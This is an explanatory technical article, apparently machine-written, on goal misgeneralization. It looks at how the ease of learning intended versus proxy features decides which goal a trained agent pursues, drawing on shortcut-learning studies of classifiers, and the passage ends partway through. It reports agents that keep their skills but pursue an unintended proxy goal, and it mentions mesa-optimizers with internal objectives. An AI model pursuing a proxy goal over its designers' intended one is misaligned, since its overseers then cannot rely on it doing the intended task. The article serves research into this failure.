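# How the relative learnability of intended and proxy features shapes goal misgeneralization experiments

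## What does a designer choose when pairing an intended goal with a proxy?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designer didn't intend. Researchers usually demonstrate it with a testbed, a pair of training and test environments built to show which goal the agent has learned. During training, two features of the environment, such as an object and its location, predict reward equally well. At test time, the researchers separate the two features and observe which one the agent follows. Because both features predict the training reward, the result depends largely on which one the network learns more easily. Most controlled evidence about ease of learning comes from image classifiers, with much less from agents.

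### A maze with one yellow star

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to increase those rewards. In the experiments discussed here, the policy is a neural network that takes in a picture of the environment and outputs a move.

In an invented example, an agent moves through a maze one square at a time. The only reward is 1 for touching a yellow star, which also ends the episode. A program generates new walls and a new starting square for every episode but always puts the star in the top right corner. The mazes this program can produce, with their probabilities, make up the training distribution. After enough training, the agent reaches the star quickly even in mazes it has never seen. The designer then changes the program so that the star can be on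 any square, and the mazes it now produces make up the test distribution.

The agent may go to the star, wherever it is. It may get stuck or wander, which means its skills did not carry over. Or it may get past every wall and reach the empty top right corner, which is goal misgeneralization. Here the star is the intended feature, the one the designer wants the agent to pursue, and the corner is the proxy feature, which happened to coincide with the star.

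Langosco, Koch and colleagues define goal misgeneralization formally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The agent trains on a reward function R, the intended objective, but at test time it earns little of R while appearing to optimize some other reward R′, its behavioural objective. To distinguish such an agent from a broken one, they compare how well two mixtures explain its path: one of agents, each pursuing some reward function, and one of "devices", fixed rules with no goal behind them. If test reward is low and the agent mixture makes the observed paths more probable on average, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. In a small gridworld, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old location was an agent, and about 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and behaved randomly off it. The method is intractable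 in large environments, so there they infer the goal from where the agent goes.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) offers a definition that covers any learning system. It adds the requirement that the model be capable of the intended task in the test setting, meaning that a little tuning would bring the behaviour out. Behaviour that amounts to performing a task well is enough to count as having a goal, even without an inner representation of the goal or anything like a desire. The paper also distinguishes this failure from specification gaming, where the designer rewards the wrong thing. In the maze, the reward was right every time but underspecified.

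### The two empty cells

A table of the squares an agent can stand on shows the underspecification. Feature A is the star and feature B is the corner.

| | Corner (B present) | Elsewhere (B absent) |
|---|---|---|
| **Star here (A present)** | occurs in training, reward 1 | never occurs in training |
| **No star here (A absent)** | never occurs in training | occurs in training, reward 0 |

Training supplies a reward for only two of the four cells. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, there are four ways to fill in the other two, each corresponding to a different goal: reach the star, reach the corner, reach either one, or reach the star only when it is in the corner. All four goals give the same reward in every training episode, so more episodes from the same program would not distinguish them.

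A conflict test puts both missing combinations, a star away from the corner and a corner without a star, in one maze, so that following each feature requires a different action. An agent that had learned to pursue either feature would head for whichever was nearer, so the designer has to vary the distances before attributing the result to one feature.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) used the same layout for image classifiers. Its training set paired colour, shape and scale so that any one of them was enough to predict the label. These images lie on the diagonal of a grid of all cue combinations. The off-diagonal images are held out for testing and show which cue the network relies on.

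For agents, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, carry the idea from single squares to whole levels, a level being one particular layout of the environment. Write Opt(g, θ) for the set of policies that earn the highest expected return for goal g in level θ, where the return is the sum of rewards with later ones discounted. A level is non-distinguishing when

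Opt(proxy, θ) ⊆ Opt(true, θ),

so that every policy which is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. With the star in the corner, the shortest path to one is the shortest path to the other. The condition runs in one direction only, because what matters is whether training ever penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy.

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when some training levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of these levels in training is no larger than the shortfall from optimal return that the training process tolerates, then some policy within that tolerance pursues the proxy optimally after deployment, at the true goal's expense. They prove only that such a policy is possible, and say explicitly that they do not model inductive bias, the tendency of a network and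 its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data as well.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the example of a lamp that always lights ten seconds after a button is pressed, and never otherwise, with reward depending on the light. The delay is in principle enough to show that the reward depends on the light rather than the press. But an agent whose goal is button presses behaves identically to one whose goal is light, so training that selects on behaviour alone cannot favour either.

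### What the designer settles beforehand

The designer chooses the intended feature and the proxy, and so decides what kinds of feature the experiment compares, such as an object with a location or a colour with a shape. The environment may also contain proxies the designer didn't choose. For example, Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that seems to have learned to move right might instead have learned to move toward a tall, left-facing wall. They ran extra tests to distinguish the two.

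The designer also chooses how to present each feature to the network. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, showed their maze agents 128 × 128 colour images, in which red and blue each occupy one colour channel; black was the least salient feature in their set. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their agents 15 × 15 grids of zeros and ones, where an object is a mark in a cell with essentially no outline or contrast. A "colour" or an "object" may therefore be a very different input in one testbed than in another.

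The designer also chooses how strongly the goal and proxy correlate. The invented program could place the star off the corner in one maze out of a hundred, putting a little data into the empty cells. The amount needed to prevent misgeneralization seems to vary with the pair. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on randomly sampled mazes with cheese as the true goal, agents whose proxy was the corner misgeneralized until about 10% of training levels separated the corner from the cheese. With a dish as the proxy, 1% was enough. Both experiments used the same algorithm and basic network design, but the environments differed in more than the proxy, so the tenfold gap is only suggestive.

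Finally, the designer decides which feature to call intended, and this decision does not affect training. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent usually chose the gem. They write that this is goal misgeneralization if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". If the designer had wanted the agent to collect yellow objects, the same behavior would have counted as a success.

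### Which proxies should one expect an agent to learn?

Langosco and colleagues suggest two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be diverse enough to teach robust skills, since agents otherwise tend to memorize sequences of moves that fail under any change. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but not in the test. The maze meets the first condition with its random walls and the second with its fixed star.

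They add that the conditions are "by no means sufficient", because neither guarantees that the agent learns the proxy. They also regard both as weak assumptions, which nearly any realistic task would satisfy. Inductive bias then decides which goal the agent learns. Shah and colleagues reach the same point from their own definition, which establishes that either goal could result but does not predict which one will.

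Langosco and colleagues expect that learned proxies will tend to be easier to learn than the intended objective. A proxy may use features that are simpler or that the model's inductive biases favour. It may also be denser, giving feedback more often. For example, the agent can make progress towards the top right at every step, but it touches the star only once per episode.

Three years earlier, Hubinger and colleagues had made a similar argument about mesa-optimizers, learned models that themselves search for actions scoring well on an internal objective. They hypothesized that such models tend towards proxies that are easier to optimize and simpler to specify in terms of the input. A model that pursues the true objective must work out, as it runs, how its observations bear on that objective, while a model with a good proxy built in can use that computation for planning. A proxy can also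 have a shorter description if it refers to things already in the input, which they illustrated with evolution. Early humans could not perceive DNA, so a drive to spread one's genes would have required an innate model of genetics, whereas pain and food are directly present in the senses. They also suspected that step-by-step training would build the proxy first, because it depends on fewer other parts being in place.

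These arguments are informal, and one of them applies poorly to testbeds. Hubinger and colleagues reason that proxies far outnumber the intended objective, so some proxy is likely to be simpler than it. But a testbed's designer has usually chosen one particular proxy, which may be harder to learn than the intended goal. It is also unclear what counts as simple. "The corner" seems like a short description to a person, but a convolutional network applies the same detectors all over an image, so it might well learn to detect a yellow star more easily than an absolute position.

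A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, framed the guess in terms of parameters. It suggested that the simpler goal fixes fewer of a network's weights, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one. A commenter replied that the order in which things are learned might matter more, but neither person had run an experiment.

All such explanations risk being circular. Langosco and colleagues infer that their agent's proxy was easier to learn after seeing that the agent had learned it. Ease of learning can explain why the agent learned the proxy only if we can establish it without relying on that result.

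### Terms for ease of learning

The main distinction comes from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), a study of classifiers. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label or, for an agent, the reward. In the paper's synthetic data, each feature is a number z and the label y is either +1 or −1, so predictivity is the probability that y equals the sign of z, and 0.5 is chance. In the maze, the star and the corner both have a predictivity of 1.

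A feature's availability is how easily a given model can extract and use it, regardless of its predictivity. Hermann and colleagues varied availability by scaling up one of two features before mixing both into the input. Both features had a predictivity of 0.9, but the networks relied more on the amplified one. Here, salience means how strongly a feature shows in the input, for instance through its size, contrast or repetition. It is one of several sources of availability, since a large feature can still be hard to use if recovering it takes many steps of computation.

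Decodability is how well a feature can be predicted from a network's internal activations. To measure it, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, froze a classifier, trained a single linear layer on its activations to predict a feature such as shape or texture, and scored the layer's accuracy. The same test works on an untrained network. A network may not use a feature that is decodable from its activations. In their classifiers, features irrelevant to the task remained decodable above chance after training.

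Relative learnability is how much more readily a given model and training method acquire one feature than the other when both are equally predictive. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that "shortcut" features, the tempting but unreliable cues that classifiers pick up, also have to be defined by comparing one feature with another, and that the field has no agreed formal definition of them.

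Whether a corner or a colour is easy to learn also depends on the model and the training method. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models had almost no bias towards available features, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on an earlier finding that a feature's influence depends on both how extractable it is after pretraining and the evidence that fine-tuning provides. Langosco and colleagues found that even within one agent, the component choosing actions and the component estimating future reward learned different proxies from the same levels.

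In practice, predictivity and availability are not fully independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose as its correlation with the true label rose. A comparison of two features is therefore least confounded when both predict the reward equally well, as they do by construction in a testbed with two empty cells.

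## What makes one feature easier to learn than another?

To compare the availability of two features, researchers need to control how predictive each one is, which is rarely possible with photographs or game screens. Hermann and colleagues gained this control by generating their data from two hidden numbers and choosing how to encode each number in the network's input. Their networks are classifiers, as are all the others in this section.

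### How the inputs are built

Each example has a label y and two hidden numbers, z₁ and z₂. The first is the potential shortcut and the second is the core feature. The generator draws each number from a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on μ for positive examples and on −μ for negative ones, so a larger μ separates the two classes more cleanly. The experimenter can therefore set a feature's predictivity, ρ, to any value between 0.5 and 1 by choosing

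μ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1),

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. A predictivity of 0.9 needs a μ of about 1.28, and 0.85 needs about 1.04. Within a class the two numbers also vary together, with a covariance of 0.6 in most of the experiments.

The next step turns the hidden numbers into an input of 100 values. Each feature gets a fixed random direction w of length 1, and its contribution to the input is

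e = α · w · z.

The factor α is a feature's amplification, and only the ratio α₁/α₂ between the two features matters. Amplification covers both magnitude (how widely the feature's values range) and redundancy (how often the feature repeats). The two are interchangeable here because writing the same number into four input positions instead of one doubles the length of the vector that carries it, just as doubling the number would.

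Nesting, written η, is the number of nonlinear layers that hide a feature. The generator passes e through η layers of a fixed random network, each of which mixes the values and applies tanh, an S-shaped function. A classifier has to undo three layers to recover the feature when η = 3, but none when η = 0. The generator then adds the two contributions to form the input. In principle, neither amplification nor nesting changes how well an ideal learner could predict the label.

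### Reliance and shortcut bias

After training, Hermann and colleagues test the network on 900 probes that cover a 30 × 30 grid of z₁ and z₂ values, including combinations in which the two signs disagree. Writing ŷ for the network's decision, coded as 0 or 1, and n for the number of probes, they define

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z₁)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z₂)| ).

A classifier that uses only the shortcut outputs 1 on the 450 probes where z₁ is positive, so the first sum is 450. The positive and negative signs of z₂ cancel in the second sum, so reliance is 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0.

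A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since the shortcut carries some information about the label and even a perfect statistician would make some use of it. The paper therefore subtracts the reliance of an optimal classifier, found by linear discriminant analysis, which computes the best straight boundary between two bell-shaped clouds of points. The difference is the shortcut bias:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier.

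When both predictivities are 0.9, the optimal classifier weights the features equally, so its reliance is 0 and the bias equals the network's reliance. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the core's is 0.9, the formulas above imply that the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut and has a reliance of roughly −0.7. Even a network that used both features equally would then have a bias of about 0.7.

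The subtraction has no clear counterpart in a testbed. When the star is always in the corner, no weighting of the two features is uniquely optimal, so the optimum provides no definite baseline to subtract. A conflict test measures something closer to raw reliance.

### Amplification, depth and nesting

The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. It trained on 3,200 examples, and Hermann and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs.

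The networks favoured the amplified feature when both features had a predictivity of 0.9. They also showed a shortcut bias when the shortcut was less predictive than the core feature (0.85 against 0.9) but had 64 times its amplification. The pattern held when the covariance was 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6. The authors conclude that availability can override predictivity, but a positive bias is not quite enough to establish this. The one network whose decision surface they plot had a bias of 0.53, and at a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, a bias of that size would still leave the core feature with slightly more influence. The claim that networks can rely more on the less predictive feature therefore depends on their raw reliance scores, which the paper reports separately.

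On the same data, with the amplification ratio at 64 and the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85, deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones. The researchers then changed only the activation function of a network with two hidden layers, with both features' predictivities at 0.9 and the amplification ratio at 32. ReLU and tanh units both produced a larger bias than linear units.

To test nesting, they gave both features the same amplification, left the shortcut in plain form and hid the core feature behind a varying number of layers. The networks favoured the shortcut, which agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's earlier finding that networks tend to favour whichever feature is easier to decode before training. The nesting result averages only three runs, so it is less secure than the amplification results.

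Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, made features hard to extract in a different way. Each feature is the parity of a hidden half of the bits in a d-bit string, meaning whether those bits contain an odd number of ones. Longer strings make a feature less available, and flipping some of the labels makes it less predictive. In one experiment, five short features each had a predictivity of 0.6, and a sixth, longer feature predicted the label perfectly. With 8,000 training examples, both a transformer and a plain multilayer network fitted the data almost completely, but both struggled to learn the perfect feature once it was ten bits long, unless the weak features were only two bits each.

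In single-feature experiments, Paren found that transformers tolerated noisy labels better than multilayer networks but did worse on long strings. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the difference can't be attributed to architecture alone. Parity is also an extreme case, because knowing only some of the relevant bits gives no hint about the answer, whereas most visual features offer partial clues.

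A feature's availability also depends partly on training history, whereas amplification and nesting describe only the input. According to *Representation biases* (2025), easy features take up more of a network's internal representation than hard ones, but the gap narrows if the network learns the hard feature first. A feature's prevalence in the dataset also affects the gap.

### Pixel footprint

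The most direct way to amplify a visual feature is to make it larger. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested the effect of size with ten simple features: four coloured circles, three shapes and three textures. Each class in their training sets combined two of these features on a black background. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, then showed it images that paired features from different classes. A feature's preference score was the share of those images in which the network chose that feature's class.

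The score rose roughly in line with the number of pixels a feature covered. When the researchers swapped the pixel counts of the largest and smallest features, the order of preference reversed. At similar pixel counts, they saw no strong preference for colour, shape or texture.

Wolff and Wolff also reduced a feature's influence on the network without changing its size. Randomly varying the hue of the blue circle lowered its score, and shifting its colour toward that of the green circle lowered both scores. Leaving the blue circle out of some of its class's training images also reduced its influence. They warn that enlarging a feature only in the test images can make an unchanged network appear to prefer it, and they suspect that this partly explains the well-known texture preference of networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

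Hermann and colleagues varied both size and predictivity. They drew z₁ as a circle and z₂ as a square at random positions in a 224 × 224 image, and coloured each object according to its value. The base size was 400 pixels, less than 1% of the image, and the circle ranged from one to five times that. With both predictivities at 0.9, a ResNet-18 became more biased toward the circle as the circle grew. With the circle at four times the base size, the bias remained even when the circle was less predictive than the square. Both objects conveyed their values through colour, so the growing bias at equal predictivity is good evidence for an effect of size alone.

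*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* measures availability on handwritten digits, with a small patch in the corner as the shortcut. The patch's availability to a small ReLU network increased as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. The study calculates availability from how well a feature's labels line up with the patterns the network learns fastest, rather than by counting decisions on conflict images, so it supports the size effect with a different kind of evidence.

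### Natural images

Researchers can't directly set a feature's availability in photographs, but they can look for influence that its predictivity doesn't explain. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models to tell waterbirds from land birds in composite pictures. The bird predicted the label with a reliability of 0.99, and the researchers varied how well the background, water or land, predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they disagreed. The gap grew far more than it would for an optimal classifier. They found the same pattern in celebrity faces, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the other feature.

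They then altered the backgrounds, training at least 500 models for each kind of alteration. Accuracy on the conflicting pictures improved when the bird was larger, when parts of the background were missing, or when the background was grey, noisy or blurred. Enlarging the bird both makes it more available and leaves less background, so the other alterations, which affect only the background, are easier to interpret. They suggest that a background's extent, colour and fine detail all contribute to its availability. The effects also appeared in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, in which only the final layer was trainable.

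### The kernel analysis

The paper also derives the bias mathematically for networks with one hidden layer. The wider such a network is, the more closely its training resembles kernel regression, which predicts a new input's label from its similarity to the training inputs. The network's neural tangent kernel measures this similarity. This kernel is the dot product of two inputs for a linear network, but for a ReLU network it also depends nonlinearly on the angle between them.

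To find out how much the predictions depend on a feature, Hermann and colleagues rescale that feature slightly and calculate how quickly the resulting prediction function departs from the original one. They call this sensitivity ζ and use higher derivatives where the lower ones show no difference between the features. In a linear network, |ζ₁| and |ζ₂| are equal at every order. In a ReLU network they are equal up to the eighth derivative, and at the ninth

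|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670 · (α₁α₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ · (α₁²μ₁² − α₂²μ₂²) / (α₁²μ₁² + α₂²μ₂²)⁹.

Only the difference in the middle can change sign, so the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product αμ. If the two values of μ are equal, the more amplified feature always has the larger product. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the other feature 0.9, the network would be equally sensitive to both when the shortcut is amplified about 1.24 times as much. The formula gives the direction of the bias but doesn't predict how large it will be in a trained network.

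The proof assumes a very wide network with fully connected layers, features in plain form, and almost no spread within each class. It also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Kernel regression on 50 training samples with the exact ReLU kernel showed the same pattern in the direction of the bias, but that check used a standard deviation of only 0.01. With so little spread, both features predict the label almost perfectly whatever μ is, so μ measures how far apart the classes lie rather than how often the feature is wrong. The theory therefore fits a testbed better than it fits noisy data, and 1.24 is not a reliable threshold for features that are right 85% or 90% of the time.

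*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* calls the small-spread assumption "somewhat risky". Its analysis shows that when examples vary noticeably within their clusters, even a linear network gives more weight to features shared by the larger clusters. Without that spread, the weights don't depend on cluster size. The effect could matter in a testbed where a small minority of levels distinguishes the goal from the proxy.

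The result for linear networks is also narrower than the word "unbiased" suggests. Under the paper's assumptions a linear kernel can produce predictions of only one form, so rescaling a feature multiplies the whole prediction by a constant, which the calculation then cancels out. Written in terms of the hidden numbers, that one form is proportional to

α₁²μ₁z₁ + α₂²μ₂z₂,

which already gives more weight to an amplified feature. The experiments did find almost no bias in linear networks, but in those experiments both features were sometimes wrong, and the errors gave training a reason to settle on a particular weighting. Two perfect features provide no such reason. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, likewise report that ordinary training produces shortcut learning even when the stable feature fully determines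 the label and the shortcut adds no information.

### From classifiers to mazes

Applying these findings to maze agents is an inference, because none of the experiments involved an agent. In the circle-and-square images, the network needed only an object's colour and could ignore its position, whereas a maze agent has to locate an object and reach it. An agent's actions also generate its training data, so whatever it learns to approach early affects what it sees later. Still, each factor corresponds to a choice a maze designer makes, often without meaning to influence the result.

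The clearest case is the size of an object's sprite, the small picture that represents it. Doubling a sprite's width and height quadruples its area, and the ResNet-18 was biased toward the less predictive circle at that same four-to-one ratio. Goal misgeneralization should therefore be less likely when a large star is paired with a small proxy object, and more likely when their sizes are swapped. The findings on hue suggest that a goal whose appearance varies from level to level is at a disadvantage against a proxy that always looks the same.

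Experimenters have to judge contrast in the image the network receives. Many training setups first shrink the picture, often by averaging blocks of pixels. If a 4 × 4 star sits inside an 8 × 8 block of black floor and the block becomes one pixel, the star keeps only a quarter of its contrast. Its amplification α therefore falls by a factor of four, even though the star looks bright on the designer's screen. Shrinking can also affect comparisons between colour and shape in mazes, since it may blur an object's outline but leave its colour visible.

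Colour also determines how many input channels an object occupies. On a black background, a pure red sprite changes one of the three colour channels, while a white sprite of the same size and per-channel brightness changes all three. The white sprite therefore changes the input vector by √3, or about 1.7, times as much in Euclidean distance. If an environment instead gives each kind of object its own channel of zeros and ones, every object has the same contrast, and detecting one takes almost no computation.

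Repeating a cue should also act like amplification. A tinted floor or a row of identical markers repeats the same information across the image, as does the water behind a waterbird. By the measure used in the vector experiments, nine copies of a feature triple its amplification. The gain could be larger or smaller in a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the whole image.

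Relations between objects are the nearest equivalent of nesting. A network can identify "the yellow object" from one patch of the image, but to identify "the gem nearest the door" it must find several objects and compare distances. If a relational goal coincides with a single-object proxy, the proxy has an advantage at any sprite size. Locations are harder to rank. The top right corner of a maze has no pixels of its own to enlarge or brighten, and the computation needed to identify it depends on whether the network's later layers retain information about where in the image a signal came from.

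## Why does training settle on the easier feature when both predict reward perfectly?

If two features both predict the reward perfectly, a network could use either one, or both equally, and fit the training data equally well. Availability must therefore affect which of the many possible solutions training reaches from the network's starting weights. A model with only two weights shows how. The later experiments used image and vector classifiers, and the last example is a reinforcement learning agent.

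### A model with two weights

Suppose a number z, sometimes positive and sometimes negative, reaches a linear model through two inputs at different scales. The shortcut input is a_s·z, the core input is a_c·z, and the model has to output z itself. Its output is

f = w_s·a_s·z + w_c·a_c·z,

where w_s and w_c are the weights. The model makes no error whenever w_s·a_s + w_c·a_c = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, including one that ignores the core input and one that ignores the shortcut.

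Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly moves each one a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error. The step for weight i is proportional to

a_i · (1 − w_s·a_s − w_c·a_c).

The bracket is the remaining error, which is the same for both weights. The weights therefore grow in the ratio a_s to a_c at every step, and they stop when the bracket reaches zero, at w_i = a_i / (a_s² + a_c²). Since feature i contributes w_i·a_i·z to the output, its share of the output is

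a_i² / (a_s² + a_c²).

A feature's scale affects its contribution to the output twice, because a larger input makes its weight grow faster and is then multiplied by that larger weight. If the shortcut's scale is 4 times the core feature's, the shortcut supplies 16/17 of the output, or 94%. If the ratio is only 1.2, it supplies 1.44/2.44, or 59%.

In a conflict test, the shortcut input carries z and the core input carries −z. The first model outputs about 0.88z and the second about 0.18z. If only the sign of the output determines the decision, both models follow the shortcut on every trial, even though its advantage in scale is fourfold in the first and only 20% in the second. To tell the models apart, the tester would have to vary the strength of each signal. The core feature determines the decision in the first model only when its signal is more than 16 times as strong as the shortcut's,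 and in the second when it is more than 1.44 times as strong.

Real networks start from random weights, so a small advantage is less decisive. Suppose a_c is 1 and each starting weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. At a ratio of 1.2, the shortcut ends up with the larger share in about 88% of runs, and at a ratio of 4, in practically all of them. A designer who trains one agent on a closely matched pair could therefore get a clear result that a different seed would reverse.

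### Why noisy data hides the effect

The linear models that Hermann and colleagues trained showed almost no shortcut bias, which seems to contradict this calculation. But the features in their data sometimes predicted the wrong label, so the data favoured one particular weighting.

The two-weight model behaves the same way if each input has independent noise of equal variance before scaling. The best prediction then takes half its output from each feature, whatever the scales. Gradient descent eventually reaches that solution because the weight on the smaller input can grow to offset the difference in scale. With a scale ratio of 4 and noise variance at 1% of the signal's, the model first reaches a split of roughly 94 to 6 in favor of the larger input, then moves toward 50 to 50 about 900 times more slowly.

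Without noise, nothing causes that drift, so the model stays wherever it first reached zero error. This is the case in a testbed with perfectly correlated features. Hermann and colleagues found a further bias in nonlinear networks, and derived it from the networks' kernels. This bias appears even when the data favours one weighting.

### Gradient starvation

In the two-weight model, the shortcut and core weights both learn from the same remaining error, so any error the shortcut weight removes can no longer train the core weight. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, argue that something similar happens in deep classifiers. Once a network has learned one feature well enough to classify an example, that example contributes little gradient for learning any other.

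In a two-class network trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the gradient from each example scales with 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. That probability is about 0.5 at the start of training. If colour alone raises it to 0.99, the scaling factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01, which leaves a fiftieth of the original signal for learning the object's shape.

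The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which applied it to features that occur often within a class and slow the learning of rarer ones. In a maze where the star is always in the corner, the two features are equally frequent. Pezeshki and colleagues cover this case too, because their account depends on a feature's strength. They approximate a very wide network as linear in its parameters, and define features as separate directions in its gradients, each with a strength s. If r_j is the trained network's response to feature j, then feature i starves feature j when

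dr_j / d(s_i²) < 0.

Feature i starves feature j when strengthening i lowers the trained network's response to j, although j itself has not changed. Assuming two classes and a penalty on large weights, the stronger of two slightly coupled features provably starves the weaker one. These features are mathematical directions, which needn't correspond to anything a designer would name, such as a star or a corner.

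A slight change in the data can cause starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the crescents with a gap of 0.1, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, changing the optimizer or adding common regularizers such as dropout did not restore the curved boundary.

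One test of the explanation changed the loss through a method called spectral decoupling. It penalizes large outputs instead of large weights, so the network can't become so confident that it stops learning from its examples. The test used coloured digits, with colour matching the label in 80% or 90% of training images and mostly contradicting it at test time. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test images right, a network with the new penalty got 68.4%, and a network trained on grey digits got 73.0%. When shown colour with no digit, the first two networks both answered by colour. The penalty had therefore led the network to learn shape as well as colour.

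This is good evidence that the usual loss had been hindering the learning of shape, with two reservations. Deliberately wrong labels limited shape to 75% accuracy in training, so colour was both easier to learn and more predictive. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned the penalty on images from the test environment, and they present the result as a probe of what the penalty can do rather than a fair comparison. On celebrity photographs where hair colour correlated with gender, a variant of the penalty raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 40% to 83%, but it needed four separately tuned settings.

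They also borrow a thought experiment about a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. The book contains everything needed to learn chess, but a network that has learned to follow the arrows makes no mistakes to learn from. They accept that the network learns the arrows, but object that it never learns chess as well.

In reinforcement learning, updates can also shrink once an agent learns to predict its reward, although none of these experiments tested this effect. Many algorithms scale each update by the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward it expected. An agent that always reaches the star, and has learned to expect that, therefore gets updates close to zero, whichever feature it used to get there.

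### Extreme simplicity bias

Starvation could leave a network with a weak second feature or none at all. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained on the datasets they built did not learn the second feature, a result they call extreme simplicity bias. (*Goal Misgeneralization* has a different Shah as its first author.)

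"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly using that feature alone. In a "linear" feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one piece separates them. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate across five regions of the number line, so separating them takes four pieces. The paper's main dataset has one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, all perfectly predictive. A random rotation mixes the features together before the network receives them.

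Replacing a feature's value in each test example with the value from a randomly chosen example shows whether a trained network uses that feature. This scrambling keeps the values realistic but breaks their link to the label. Scrambling the linear feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, while scrambling all 49 slab features at once left both their performance and their confidence unchanged. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way.

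Networks could learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy on them after the researchers removed the linear feature. But a network with 2,000 hidden units still relied exclusively on the simple feature even when there were 249 complex ones. In a dataset with one 5-slab feature and many 7-slab features, the networks used only the 5-slab one. Whether networks used a slab feature therefore depended on which other features were available.

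An image version of the experiment stacked a handwritten 0 on top of a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 on top of a truck. Four standard architectures, including ResNet50 and DenseNet121, classified by the digit and ignored the vehicle. But GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, given one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many noise inputs. After a few training steps, the network classifies almost perfectly. Its weights on the linear feature are large, but its weights on the slab feature have barely moved from their random starting values. A likely reason is that one unit can start using the linear feature immediately, whereas the network must combine several units to use the slab feature. One class of the slab feature sits at 0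 and the other at −1 and 1, so if −1 and 1 are equally common, the feature's average value is the same in both classes.

In a more worrying experiment, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the 7-slab features were always right. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right, although they would have reached 100% without it. Their accuracy on the training set was between 98% and nearly 100%, so they had apparently memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning a feature that explained them. A wide search over training settings did not help. Occasional counterexamples in training may therefore not stop a network from relying on a proxy.

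All these datasets pair a very simple feature with a much more complex one. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations of extreme bias used partly synthetic data, because the field lacks a general definition of a feature. Most testbeds pair features of more similar difficulty, so an experiment that compares several ordinary visual features is a better guide to them.

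### Equally valid cues

Scimeca and colleagues ran such an experiment with colour, shape, scale and orientation in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. Each 64 × 64 pixel image showed one simple figure on a black background. Each cue had three values, and in training each value of one cue always appeared with the same value of the others. Other properties, such as position, varied at random.

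The researchers tested each network on all combinations of cue values and scored each cue by how often the network gave the answer that cue implied. A network that used only colour would score 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue, the chance rate with three classes. They repeated each run with ten random initializations.

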